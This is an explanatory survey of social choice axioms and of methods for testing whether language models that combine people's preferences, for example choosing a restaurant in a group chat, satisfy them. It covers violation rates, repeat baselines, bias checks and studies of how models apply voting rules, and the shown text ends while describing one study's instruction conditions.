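# Social choice axioms and language models that combine people's preferences

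## Combining preferences and the axioms a fair rule should meet

Social choice theory studies how a group, such as an electorate or a hiring committee, can turn its members' separate preferences into one decision. Two Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, founded the field in the late eighteenth century and disagreed about how to count ranked ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950 with a new approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that earlier writers studied how particular voting procedures behaved, whereas Arrow began with properties that a procedure ought to have and looked for procedures that have them. Social choice theorists call these properties axioms. Arrow described his as value judgments, and they are not self-evident truths like the axioms of geometry.

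Language models now take part in group decisions in two roles. As an aggregator, the model takes several people's preferences and returns a single choice, as a voting rule does. In *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI announced a feature that lets friends, family or coworkers make decisions together in a conversation with the model, and its first example is organizing a group dinner. As a voter, the model fills in a ballot for itself or on behalf of a person. In *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), NPR reported that some Americans were asking AI to research their midterm ballots and even to decide whom to vote for. These people still cast their own votes, but someone who copies the chatbot's answer comes close to letting it vote for them.

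The idea of using models to represent voters is older than chatbots. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used some 18 million judgments from 1.3 million people about which lives a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a statistical model to each person's preferences, merged these models into one summary model, and applied a voting rule to the preferences it predicted. The models stand in for the voters, and a fixed rule combines the predicted preferences. A language model in a group chat also does the combining, and most of the axioms below are requirements for that step.

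### Ballots, profiles and rules

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing among a Thai restaurant, a pizzeria and a sushi bar. Ana and Ben rank Thai first, pizza second and sushi third. Carla ranks pizza first, Thai second and sushi third. Each ranking is a ballot, and the list of who cast which ballot is the profile, written P. A social choice function, written f, is a rule that takes any profile and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. For this profile, f(P) = Thai means Thai wins under the rule.

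Plurality and the Borda count are two common examples of such a function. Plurality counts only first places, so Thai wins by two to one. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Thai gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, pizza gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and sushi gets none.

A language model that combines people's preferences can be described in the same way, with the user's request as an additional input. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) write an AI system as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the request, each Pᵢ is one person's stated preferences and Y is the output. Preferences can be rankings or plain-language statements, as long as there is some way to tell which of two outputs they favour. For a fixed request, the system is a social choice function. Because such systems are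 complex and their answers vary, Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often a system violates an axiom instead of requiring that it never does.

### Five axioms

Anonymity requires that a rule's choice not depend on who cast which ballot. Suppose Ana and Carla trade ballots, so that Ana now puts pizza first and Carla puts Thai first. The profile changes, since it records who cast what, but the group has cast the same three ballots, so an anonymous rule must still choose Thai. In symbols, f(P*) = f(P) whenever P* results from two voters in P exchanging ballots. Repeated exchanges can produce any reshuffling of the voters, so an anonymous rule can use only the number of people who cast each ballot. A plurality rule that counts Ana's ballot three times because she is paying violates anonymity, since Thai wins four to one before the trade and pizza wins three to two after it.

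A rule can also satisfy anonymity merely by ignoring everybody. Bachmann and colleagues point out that such a system treats everybody equally. For example, an aggregator that answers "Thai" to every group is anonymous. Bachmann and colleagues also question whether equal weight is always right, since a decision may affect some people more than others.

Neutrality requires a rule to treat the options alike, so the aggregator that always answers "Thai" fails it. If we swap the words "Thai" and "pizza" on all three ballots, two people now rank pizza first and one ranks Thai first, so a rule that chose Thai before must now choose pizza. Noothigattu and colleagues write this as f(τ(P)) = τ(f(P)), where τ renames the options. Renaming the options and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then renaming the winner. Anonymity instead requires the winner to stay the same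 when voters trade ballots. Some institutions give up neutrality on purpose. William Zwicker's "Introduction to the Theory of Voting" (2016), a chapter in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, gives the example of legislatures that require a supermajority to amend a constitution, which favours the status quo.

Neither axiom rules out perverse choices. A "reverse Borda" rule, which elects the option with the fewest points, treats all voters alike and all options alike, yet it would choose the sushi bar that all three friends rank last. Pareto efficiency excludes this choice by requiring that y not win if everyone finds x at least as good as y and at least one person finds x better. All three friends prefer Thai to sushi, so sushi cannot win. Pizza is not excluded, because Carla prefers it to Thai. The axiom is weak and does not test for fairness, so an outcome that is ideal for one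 person and terrible for everyone else can be Pareto efficient.

Monotonicity governs what happens when a winner gains support. Thai wins, and then Carla changes her mind and moves Thai above pizza, leaving the rest of her ballot alone. Thai must still win. Formally, if f(P) = x, and P′ differs from P only in that one voter has moved x up without reordering the other options, then f(P′) = x. It is hard to imagine anyone designing a rule that breaks this, yet a popular one does. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers its ballots to their next choices, and repeats until some option has a majority. Here is Zwicker's example with restaurants for candidates and seventeen diners:

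| Number of diners | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Thai | pizza | sushi |
| 4 | pizza | sushi | Thai |
| 5 | sushi | Thai | pizza |
| 2 | pizza | Thai | sushi |

Sushi has the fewest first places, with five, and is eliminated. Its five ballots pass to Thai, which beats pizza by 11 to 6. If the last two diners move Thai from second place to first, pizza drops to four first places and is eliminated instead. Its four ballots pass to sushi, which beats Thai by 9 to 8. Thai loses because two diners ranked it higher. The rule also fails if the two ballots change one at a time, because either Thai still wins after the first change and loses after the second, or it is no longer the outright winner after the first.

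The last of the five axioms is consistency across groups, which social choice theorists also call reinforcement. If a second group of friends has separately chosen Thai and then joins Ana, Ben and Carla, the combined group should choose Thai too. With P + Q for the pooled ballots of two groups, the axiom requires that if f(P) and f(Q) have any winners in common, then f(P + Q) consists of exactly those winners. Rules that add up points satisfy it, because an option with the highest total in each group also has the highest combined total.

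### Head-to-head majorities

Condorcet judged options by head-to-head majority votes. An option that beats every other option this way is called a Condorcet winner. Among the three friends, Thai is the Condorcet winner because it beats pizza two to one and sushi three to zero.

There may be no such option. Suppose the friends' tastes were instead these:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
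| Ana | Thai | pizza | sushi |
| Ben | pizza | sushi | Thai |
| Carla | sushi | Thai | pizza |

Ana and Carla prefer Thai to pizza, Ana and Ben prefer pizza to sushi, and Ben and Carla prefer sushi to Thai. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but the majority preference is circular, so wherever they book, two of the three prefer the same alternative. This violates transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In larger groups, the majorities can be more lopsided. Zwicker describes an example with ten voters and ten options in which, whichever option wins, nine of the voters prefer the same other option.

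Cycles also create a conflict between Condorcet's standard and consistency across groups. In the earlier example, the friends chose Thai. Six colleagues then join them. Two colleagues rank pizza, Thai, sushi; two rank Thai, sushi, pizza; and two rank sushi, pizza, Thai. These rankings form a perfect cycle, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie between the foods for this group. Since Thai is the friends' choice and one of the colleagues' tied winners, consistency requires all nine people together to choose Thai. But pizza beats both Thai and sushi by 5 to 4 in the nine people's head-to-head votes, so it is the Condorcet winner. Thai still wins the Borda count, with 11 points to pizza's 10 and sushi's 6.

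With three or more options, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists violates consistency on some profile. The mathematicians John Smith and Peyton Young showed in the 1970s that the anonymous, neutral and consistent rules are exactly the scoring rules, which award points by position as Borda's does, possibly with further rounds of points to break ties. An aggregator that violates consistency may therefore do so because it follows Condorcet's standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, it is still not settled whether his standard or Borda's is better.

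### Rules that use ratings

Software that recommends films or restaurants to groups usually works from ratings, which carry more information than rankings. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, describe four standard rules. The additive rule chooses the option with the highest sum of ratings. Approval voting sets a threshold and chooses the option with the most ratings above it. The least-misery rule looks at each option's lowest rating and chooses the option for which that figure is highest, and the most-pleasure rule chooses the option with the single highest rating from anyone. The following ratings out of ten agree with the friends' original rankings:

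| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Sum (additive) | **23** | 19 | 6 |
| Ratings above 5 (approval) | 2 | **3** | 0 |
| Lowest rating (least misery) | 4 | **6** | 1 |
| Highest rating (most pleasure) | **10** | 7 | 3 |

Two of the rules choose one option and two choose another, and approval voting switches to the other pair's choice if the threshold rises from 5 to 8. All four are anonymous and neutral, and none penalises an option for receiving a higher rating, so those axioms give no reason to prefer one rule over another. The rules do differ somewhat on Pareto efficiency. The additive rule always satisfies it, but the least-misery rule can violate it because it scores a restaurant with ratings of 4, 9 and 9 the same as one with 4, 5 and 5, and may return the second as a tied winner. Waterschoot and colleagues found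 that least misery and most pleasure tend to produce long lists of ties when there are many ratings.

A drawback of the additive rule is that adding Ana's 10 to Carla's 4 assumes they both use the scale in the same way. A friend who gives only tens and zeros has more influence than one who gives only sixes and sevens. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his theory uses only rankings.

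### Why two voters can defeat every deterministic rule

If two people have opposite preferences, no rule that always names one winner without using chance can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality, even though these axioms seem like minimal requirements.

Suppose Carla stays home and sushi is closed. Ana ranks Thai over pizza, Ben ranks pizza over Thai, and the rule picks Thai. If Ana and Ben exchange ballots, anonymity requires the rule to pick Thai again. But swapping the names "Thai" and "pizza" on the original ballots produces the same new profile, so neutrality requires the rule to pick pizza. The same contradiction arises if the rule picks pizza at first, so no rule that always picks a single option can satisfy both axioms.

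A rule can satisfy both axioms by tossing a coin. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* defines anonymity and neutrality as conditions on probabilities. Under anonymity, permuting the ballots must not change the probability of any outcome. Under neutrality, if the candidates are permuted, the outcomes' probabilities must be permuted in the same way. Let p be the probability of Thai for Ana and Ben. After they exchange ballots, anonymity requires that the probability of Thai is still p, and neutrality requires that it is 1 − p. Hence p = 1 − p, and p = ½, so a rule that names a single winner can satisfy both axioms here only by choosing with equal probability. A language model that gives Ana and Ben the same answer every time must break one of the two axioms, and a tester has to distinguish such deadlocks from failures that the model could have avoided.

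The problem extends beyond pairs. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that if the number of voters is divisible by any whole number from 2 up to the number of options, then no anonymous, neutral and Pareto-efficient rule always names a single winner. This rules out such a rule for three friends choosing among three restaurants, because their rankings can form a majority cycle, but not for five friends choosing among three. The theorem requires Pareto efficiency because a rule could otherwise stay neutral by choosing an option nobody wants. If Ana and Ben both rank sushi last, for example, swapping "Thai" and "pizza" leaves sushi where it was, so a neutral rule could choose sushi.

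The simplest case has two options and an odd number of voters. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule that always picks one winner. Any other rule that always picks one winner must, on some profile, let x win with fewer votes than y. If enough voters then switch from y to x to swap the two totals, monotonicity requires that x still win, but anonymity and neutrality require that y win, so the rule cannot satisfy all three axioms.

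In practice, a voting rule needs a way to break ties. Using a fixed order of options violates neutrality, and giving a chairperson the casting vote violates anonymity. French electoral law breaks ties in favour of the older candidate. The town of San Teodoro in the Philippines settled its tied 2013 mayoral election with a coin toss.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow wanted a rule that combines individual rankings into a group ranking of all the options, rather than just picking a winner, and his theorem concerns five demands on such a rule. It must accept any combination of individual rankings. Its output must be a genuine ranking, possibly with ties, and therefore transitive. If everyone prefers A to B, so must the group. No one may be a dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's whatever the others think. The group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how individuals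 rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) notes that head-to-head majority voting meets every demand except transitivity. It also proves that any rule meeting the other four must, for some combination of individual rankings, produce a cycle through all the options, which leaves no option in first place. The Borda count always produces a transitive ranking but violates independence. For example, if Carla moves sushi from third place to second, above Thai, then Thai's lead over pizza of 5 to 4 becomes a tie at 4, even though nobody has changed how they rank Thai against pizza.

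So every aggregator that works from rankings will violate some axiom, but some axioms exclude far more rules than others, and Zwicker sorts them on this basis. Anonymity, neutrality and Pareto efficiency exclude few rules, and plurality and Borda satisfy all three if ties are allowed. Consistency and Condorcet's standard are more demanding, and each excludes some attractive rules. Independence excludes nearly every rule, and so does strategyproofness, the demand that nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, used a computer-aided proof to show that with five or more options and an even number of voters, no rule that outputs a ranking can be strategyproof, treat voters alike and respect unanimous preferences. Richer ballots loosen some of these limits. If people grade the options on a shared scale, the sums for Thai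 and pizza do not depend on anyone's grade for sushi, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts graded ballots as an escape from Arrow's result. When ballots are rankings, a model that reverses Thai and pizza because someone moved sushi is doing what a respectable voting rule might do, but Arrow's theorem does not justify a model changing its answer when Ana and Carla trade ballots in a profile with a clear winner.

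## How to turn an axiom into a test of a language model

The definition of the Borda count shows that it is anonymous, because the points depend only on how many people cast each ballot. A language model has no such definition, so a tester has to give it profiles and look at what it chooses. Bachmann and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so whether an axiom holds depends only on the prompts and outputs.

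One counterexample is enough to prove that a voting rule violates an axiom, but almost any model will slip at some point, so Bachmann and colleagues count violations over a set of test inputs. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, define the same measure for ordinary voting rules. Let A(P, c) be 1 if choosing c from profile P violates the axiom and 0 if it does not. The violation rate of f over N profiles is then

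(1/N) × Σ A(P, f(P)).

This formula suits axioms that a single profile and its winner can violate, such as Pareto efficiency. Anonymity and monotonicity each concern two profiles, so each test case is a pair of prompts. Testing consistency across groups requires three prompts per case.

### Building the pairs

The tester chooses profiles, writes a second version of each with the one change that the axiom is about, runs both versions several times, and compares the winners. The change depends on the axiom:

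| Axiom | What the tester changes | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Exchange the names on two different ballots | The winner changes |
| Neutrality | Exchange two options' names on every ballot | The winner's name does not change to match |
| Monotonicity | Move the winner up on one ballot | It stops winning |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Move a third option, keeping the order of the other two | The choice switches between those two |
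| Consistency across groups | Pool two groups that chose the same option | The pooled group chooses another |
| Participation | Leave out one person's ballot | That person prefers the new result |
| Pareto efficiency | Nothing | Another option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone |

A system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody, so Bachmann and colleagues add the participation axiom, which requires that nobody do worse by stating a preference. They would check it for every person in every test input. However, a system that ignores everybody also passes this test, because leaving out one person's preference doesn't change its output. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, where they look for the rule whose results differ least between two random halves of the voters. A rule that always gives the same answer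 would win, so they consider only rules that satisfy basic conditions such as neutrality.

The violation rate depends heavily on the choice of profiles. Caiata and colleagues generated profiles in many ways, from voters who rank at random to voters who all agree, and found that rules generally had more opportunities to violate axioms when preferences were more structured. They also renamed the options at random in each profile. Otherwise, their generator of identical voters would always have put the same option first, and a rule biased towards that option would have looked good.

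Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, sorted profiles by the kind of conflict they contain. Each profile has two people rating five options. In 600 of the 1,000 invented profiles, the additive rule and the least-misery rule choose different options. In another 200, both people have the same favourite, and in the remaining 200 their favourites differ but the two rules agree. Du then built a second set with the same proportions from real film ratings. Sorting profiles this way lets a tester see whether a model fails on every kind of profile or only when the group disagrees.

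Models respond in prose, so researchers must also match each response to an option and decide how to count responses that match none. Du used another language model for this, giving it the prompt and the response but not the name of the tested model or the hypotheses. Human coders checked 270 responses and agreed with its classifications at least 98.5% of the time on the main questions.

### Pareto efficiency when nobody can list the outcomes

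If the friends are choosing among three restaurants, a tester can check a model's answer for Pareto efficiency by going through the list. If they ask the model to plan their whole evening, there are too many possible plans to list. Bachmann and colleagues propose two ways of testing such answers.

One way to test for Pareto efficiency is to compare the model's answer with a sample of alternatives. Suppose the model plans dinner for nine o'clock, Ana wants to be home early, and Ben and Carla do not mind when they eat. If the sample contains the same plan with dinner at seven, that plan is better for Ana and no worse for the others, so the model's answer violates the axiom. Few plans picked at random will suit all three people, so a test that finds no violation may have missed a better plan. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the people affected could propose alternatives.

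The other way, which they consider more practical, is to give the model the same request without anyone's preferences. If everyone finds this generic plan at least as good as the tailored one, and someone finds it better, then collecting preferences has made the outcome worse. This test takes only one more answer per request, but it is easy to pass. A tailored plan can improve on the generic one and still be worse for all three friends than a plan the model never wrote.

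Both methods need a way to tell which of two plans each person prefers. Bachmann and colleagues mention reward models, which are trained to predict people's judgments, but errors in those predictions will distort the violation rate.

### Restating the axioms for a model that varies

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different winners. If Thai wins before the tester swaps two names and pizza wins afterwards, the change may be due to chance. The axioms therefore have to apply to the probability that each option wins.

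The earlier argument about Ana and Ben already used anonymity and neutrality in this form. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) restates Pareto efficiency to require that any option the axiom excludes have no chance of winning, so choosing one even once in a hundred runs is a violation. Monotonicity, restated in terms of probability, requires that Thai's chance of winning not fall when someone ranks it higher.

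Consistency changes more. For rules that output probabilities, it requires that if two groups would each choose the same probabilities, the combined group chooses them too. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that a rule can satisfy this version and also always elect the Condorcet winner, which is impossible for rules without chance. In the earlier example, the three friends choose Thai with certainty, while the six colleagues, whose rankings form a perfect cycle, give each food one chance in three. Because these probabilities differ, the axiom doesn't restrict the result for all nine people together. A tester should therefore say which version of consistency a model has violated.

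### The repeat baseline

Suppose a model chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Two runs of the same prompt disagree if the model chooses A and then B, or B and then A. Each has probability p(1 − p), so the chance that the answer changes is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 2% when p is 0.99. A model that chooses the same restaurant nine times in ten (p = 0.9) will change its answer in 18% of pairs of runs.

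Testers can interpret a change rate only by comparing it with this repeat baseline, but Young and Matthews (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that audits of medical models rarely report one. Du reported one and found that three recent models changed their choice on 8% to 20% of identical prompts. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests about ten or more runs on fixed inputs. If a model's internals are public, testers can read the probabilities of one-word answers directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this method to score models on six axioms of individual choice.

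An average baseline can hide a lot of variation. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented medical cases ten times each through a model that made six yes-or-no decisions per case. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. But in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model made the same decision all ten times, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. For group choices, this suggests measuring the baseline separately for close and lopsided profiles.

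A model's answers can still vary with the randomness turned off. At temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next word, Bellibatlu and colleagues found no inconsistency in three of four models on their own computer. A model they accessed through a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of pairs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces some variation to the hardware and to how many requests it processes together, and finds that this matters most for words with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

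Temperature 0 also makes the model a different aggregator. If exchanging two names lowers Thai's probability from 51% to 49%, people using the model at its normal setting will hardly notice, but at temperature 0 the winner changes every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing at the settings users get. They also advise mixing the two versions in random order, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

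### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester writes 200 profiles in which five friends choose between two restaurants. Each group includes a man and a woman who want different restaurants, and the test swaps their names but leaves the ballots in place. The tester runs each original prompt twice and each altered prompt once. The two original runs give different results for 20 profiles, or 10%. The first original run and the altered run give different results for 36 profiles, or 18%.

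The difference is 8 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two rates, which here is

√(0.18 × 0.82/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.034.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 1.2 to 14.8 points. It excludes zero, which is evidence that the names matter, but the true excess could be anywhere from tiny to almost twice the estimate.

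Wang calls this calculation correct but unnecessarily weak, because it does not account for both comparisons using the same profiles. A closely contested profile is likely to change in both. Suppose 12 profiles changed in both, 24 only after the exchange of names, and 8 only on the repeat. The 32 profiles that changed in just one comparison are 16% of the total, so the standard error becomes √((0.16 − 0.08²)/200) ≈ 0.028. The interval narrows to between 2.6 and 13.4 points without more data.

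More runs would narrow it further, but only up to a point. Wang distinguishes between noise from re-running a model on the same questions and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only the first. In an example with 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest difference that a comparison of two models can detect from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Ten runs of one profile produce 45 pairs of answers, but they are still evidence about only one profile. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated their baseline at 13.6% from four cases, and later at 8.7% from sixteen.

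The 8-point excess also understates how much the names matter. If Thai wins with probability p in the original version and q in the altered one, the two versions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this exceeds the average of the two versions' repeat rates by (p − q)². A 10-point shift in the probability therefore adds only one point to the change rate. If the altered prompts also have a repeat rate of 10%, the 8-point excess corresponds to a typical shift of √0.08, or about 28 points.

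The tester needs to repeat both versions to make this calculation. Suppose exchanging the names raises Thai's probability of winning from 50% to 90%. Two runs of the original prompt disagree half the time, and a run of the original disagrees with a run of the exchanged version equally often, so a tester who repeated only the original would see no effect. A change rate no higher than the baseline is therefore not evidence of fairness. In the first study of their audit, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 points in how often models recommended opioids, so they report no detected difference instead of claiming that none exists.

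### Who gains

The change rate must be broken down by direction to show whom the model favours. In the invented example, suppose the woman in one group wants Thai and the man wants pizza. After the exchange, her name is on the pizza ballot and his is on the Thai ballot. If the winner changes from Thai to pizza, the woman got her way both times, and if it changes from pizza to Thai, the man did. If the winner stays the same, each got their way once.

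If the 36 changes split evenly, neither sex gains overall. If 30 of them favour the man and 6 the woman, men get their way in 224 of the 400 decisions, or 56%, although men's and women's names appeared on the same ballots. Random variation is equally likely to push the winner in either direction, so this comparison does not need a repeat baseline. The standard check is McNemar's test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. For a split of 30 to 6, that probability is less than 1 in 10,000.

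Direction alone can also mislead, because a model that favours men when groups choose restaurants and women when they choose films might produce an even split over the whole test. A report should therefore give both figures. If the model sometimes makes no choice, the report should count those cases separately. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests models that judge whether texts are biased. It separates verdicts that change from "no bias" to "bias" and verdicts that change the other way, then tests whether one kind of change is more common.

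Anyone who runs many such tests should also expect some false positives. Six axioms and ten models make 60 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would appear to show a violation by chance. Young and Matthews and Du both correct for this.

### Design errors

Including tied profiles makes a model look worse than it is, because a model that always names the same winner cannot avoid a violation there, as the case of Ana and Ben showed. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) describes the symmetry behind such cases. In the three friends' cycle, replacing Thai with pizza, pizza with sushi and sushi with Thai on every ballot produces the same three ballots again, so nothing in them distinguishes one food from another. The tester can try every renaming of the options and exclude a profile from the violation rate if any renaming reproduces the same set of ballots but changes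 the name of the model's winner. The excluded profiles can go into a separate test of whether the model chooses the tied options equally often.

A test can also change two things at once. For example, a prompt might list Ana first, with Thai as her favourite, and Carla last, with pizza. If the tester swaps their ballots but leaves the names in place, the pizza ballot moves to the top of the list. A model that gives extra weight to whatever comes first would then seem to favour Ana. The tester can isolate the effect of names by swapping only the names, and the effect of order by moving whole lines, with each name still attached to its ballot. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by Young and Matthews of models that prioritise emergency patients, similarly separates the effect of sex from that of the name. One version changes the patient's sex but keeps the name, and another replaces the name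 with one from the same sex and race.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute, so a difference in results between "Ana" and "Carla" may reflect age, class or nationality. Young and Matthews use several names for each group, because with only one, a tester cannot tell a reaction to the group from a reaction to that name.

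Options of unequal quality can make a neutrality test misleading in two ways. If the prompt describes the Thai restaurant as excellent and the pizzeria as mediocre, swapping "Thai" and "pizza" on the ballots but not in the descriptions changes the facts of the case, so a different winner does not show a violation of neutrality. And if one restaurant is so good or so popular that the model always chooses it, swapping names cannot change the result, and the model gets a low violation rate because the profiles were easy. Labels such as "Option A" avoid the descriptions, but a model may prefer some labels to others, so the tester should assign them at random.

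Some tests treat one voting rule's winner as the correct answer. With the friends' ratings from earlier, Thai wins under the additive rule and pizza wins under the least-misery rule, so a tester who scores only Thai as correct would record a reasonable choice as a mistake. Du instead records whether each choice matches the additive rule, the least-misery rule, both or neither, and does not infer from a match that the model followed that rule. Anonymity tests don't need a correct answer. A model that chooses pizza for Ana, Ben and Carla passes if it is equally likely to choose pizza after they exchange names.

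## Which voting rule a model follows, and whether it can follow one it is given

Knowing voting theory, carrying out a named rule and choosing a rule when none is named are separate abilities, and researchers have tested each of them. A model can know that the Borda count is monotonic and still add up the points wrongly. Another model may carry out every named rule correctly, but that doesn't show which rule it will use when nobody names one. Friends who ask a chatbot where to eat seldom name a rule, so they depend mostly on how the model chooses.

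### Knowing voting theory

In *Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters (2026) gave ten models 25 multiple-choice questions on social choice theory and ran one of the models twice. Most questions have several correct options, and a model gets credit for a question only if it selects all the correct options and no others.

| Model | Correct out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (two runs) | 16 and 17 |
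| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking | 12 each |
| Grok, o3 | 8 each |
| Mistral | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 |

The subject matter accounts for some of the low totals. Ten of the questions are specialised ones about electing committees, dividing goods or allotting parliamentary seats. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 6 of these right and GPT-5.2 got 2. On the other 15, about rankings and the rules that choose from them, Gemini got 14 right and GPT-5.2 got 10.

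All eleven runs correctly answered that the Borda count is monotonic. Only two runs found the smallest number of voters whose rankings of four options can produce no Condorcet winner. The answer is two voters, because if they have different favourites, no option beats every other. Another question describes consistency across groups but names the second group's profile where the pooled profile should be. This seems to be a misprint, and it makes the statement false as printed. Eight runs rejected the statement, and six of those lost the point only because they rejected it.

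Peters put all the questions into a single prompt, so a low score may partly reflect confusion between questions. He switched off web access where he could, though Grok ran many searches and still scored only 8. The two runs of Gemini 3 Flash gave different answers to three questions, so a gap of a point or two between models means little. The quiz dates from February 2026, and newer models have appeared since, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which Du tested that August.

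### Carrying out a named rule

Waterschoot and colleagues tested whether four small open models that can run on an ordinary computer could apply a rule explained in the prompt. They generated 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people and gave each group 5, 10, 25 or 50 options with random ratings. For each group, they drew one of the four rating rules described earlier, put it into words and asked each model for the winner.

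Phi-4, the largest model, was right for 83% of the groups, Mistral for 73%, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 for 56% each. Phi-4 was nearly perfect up to 80 ratings (eight people rating ten options). All four models got worse from 100 ratings onwards. Ordinary software applies these rules to 400 ratings as reliably as to ten.

The models did best with the most-pleasure rule, at 82%, followed by approval voting at 69%, the additive rule at 62% and least misery at 58%. But the marking was generous, because an answer counted as correct if it included any of the tied winners. When eight people give random whole-number ratings out of ten, more than half the options get a ten from somebody, so with 50 options a random guess at the most-pleasure winner would be right more than half the time. Mistral may also have gained from naming too many options, since it named 3.8 on average, while the rules gave 2.9.

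The layout of the ratings made a large difference too. Waterschoot and colleagues gave Phi-4 the same groups in three formats, always with 50 options:

| Number of ratings | Listed by option | Listed by person | Table with a row per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

Listing ratings by option probably worked better because all four rules start with the ratings of a single option, and this format puts those ratings side by side. In a group chat, preferences arrive person by person, which was the worst format for the larger groups.

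Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy on these groups from 57% to 85%. With these examples, it was right for more than 90% of groups with 100 or 200 ratings and for 71% of those with 400. Asking for an explanation or replacing the anonymous items with film titles made no significant difference.

Du told three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, to apply each of two rules, additive and least-misery, to 250 profiles, and all 1,500 answers were correct. Each model made no errors in 500 trials, so its true error rate on such profiles is probably below 0.6%. But each profile contained only ten ratings, the smallest size that Waterschoot and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show how the newer models would do with 400 ratings.

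A model that applies a rule without error satisfies every axiom the rule satisfies. For two people and five options, naming the additive rule in the prompt should therefore make the model an anonymous, neutral and Pareto-efficient aggregator, as long as it breaks ties fairly.

### Choosing a rule when nobody names one

In one of Du's invented profiles, the person asking and a companion rate five options from 0 to 10:

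| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person asking | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Companion | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

The additive rule chooses C and the least-misery rule chooses D. Pareto efficiency excludes A, B and E, because D is better than A for the person asking and equal for the companion, better than B for the companion and equal for the person asking, and better than E for both. Pareto efficiency does not rank C against D, because the person asking prefers D and the companion prefers C.

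Whenever Du's two rules disagree, both winners are Pareto efficient, because Du used only profiles where each rule has a unique winner. If another option were at least as good for both people as a rule's winner, its sum and its lowest rating would be at least as high, so the winner would not be unique.

When the prompt left the method to the models, GPT and Qwen chose C for this profile and explained that it had the highest combined rating. Claude chose D and explained that it had the highest minimum rating. The person asking had given C a 1 out of 10.

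Du gave the three models all 2,000 profiles, half with invented ratings and half with film ratings, under three sets of instructions, for a total of 18,000 responses. The film ratings came from pairs of people on the site MovieLens who had rated at least five of the same films, on a scale from half a star to five stars. In one set of instructions, the user only asked for a joint recommendation. In another, which Du calls retaining authority over the rule, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask first if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user delegated that authority, letting the model pick a reasonable method and asking it to explain the method briefly.

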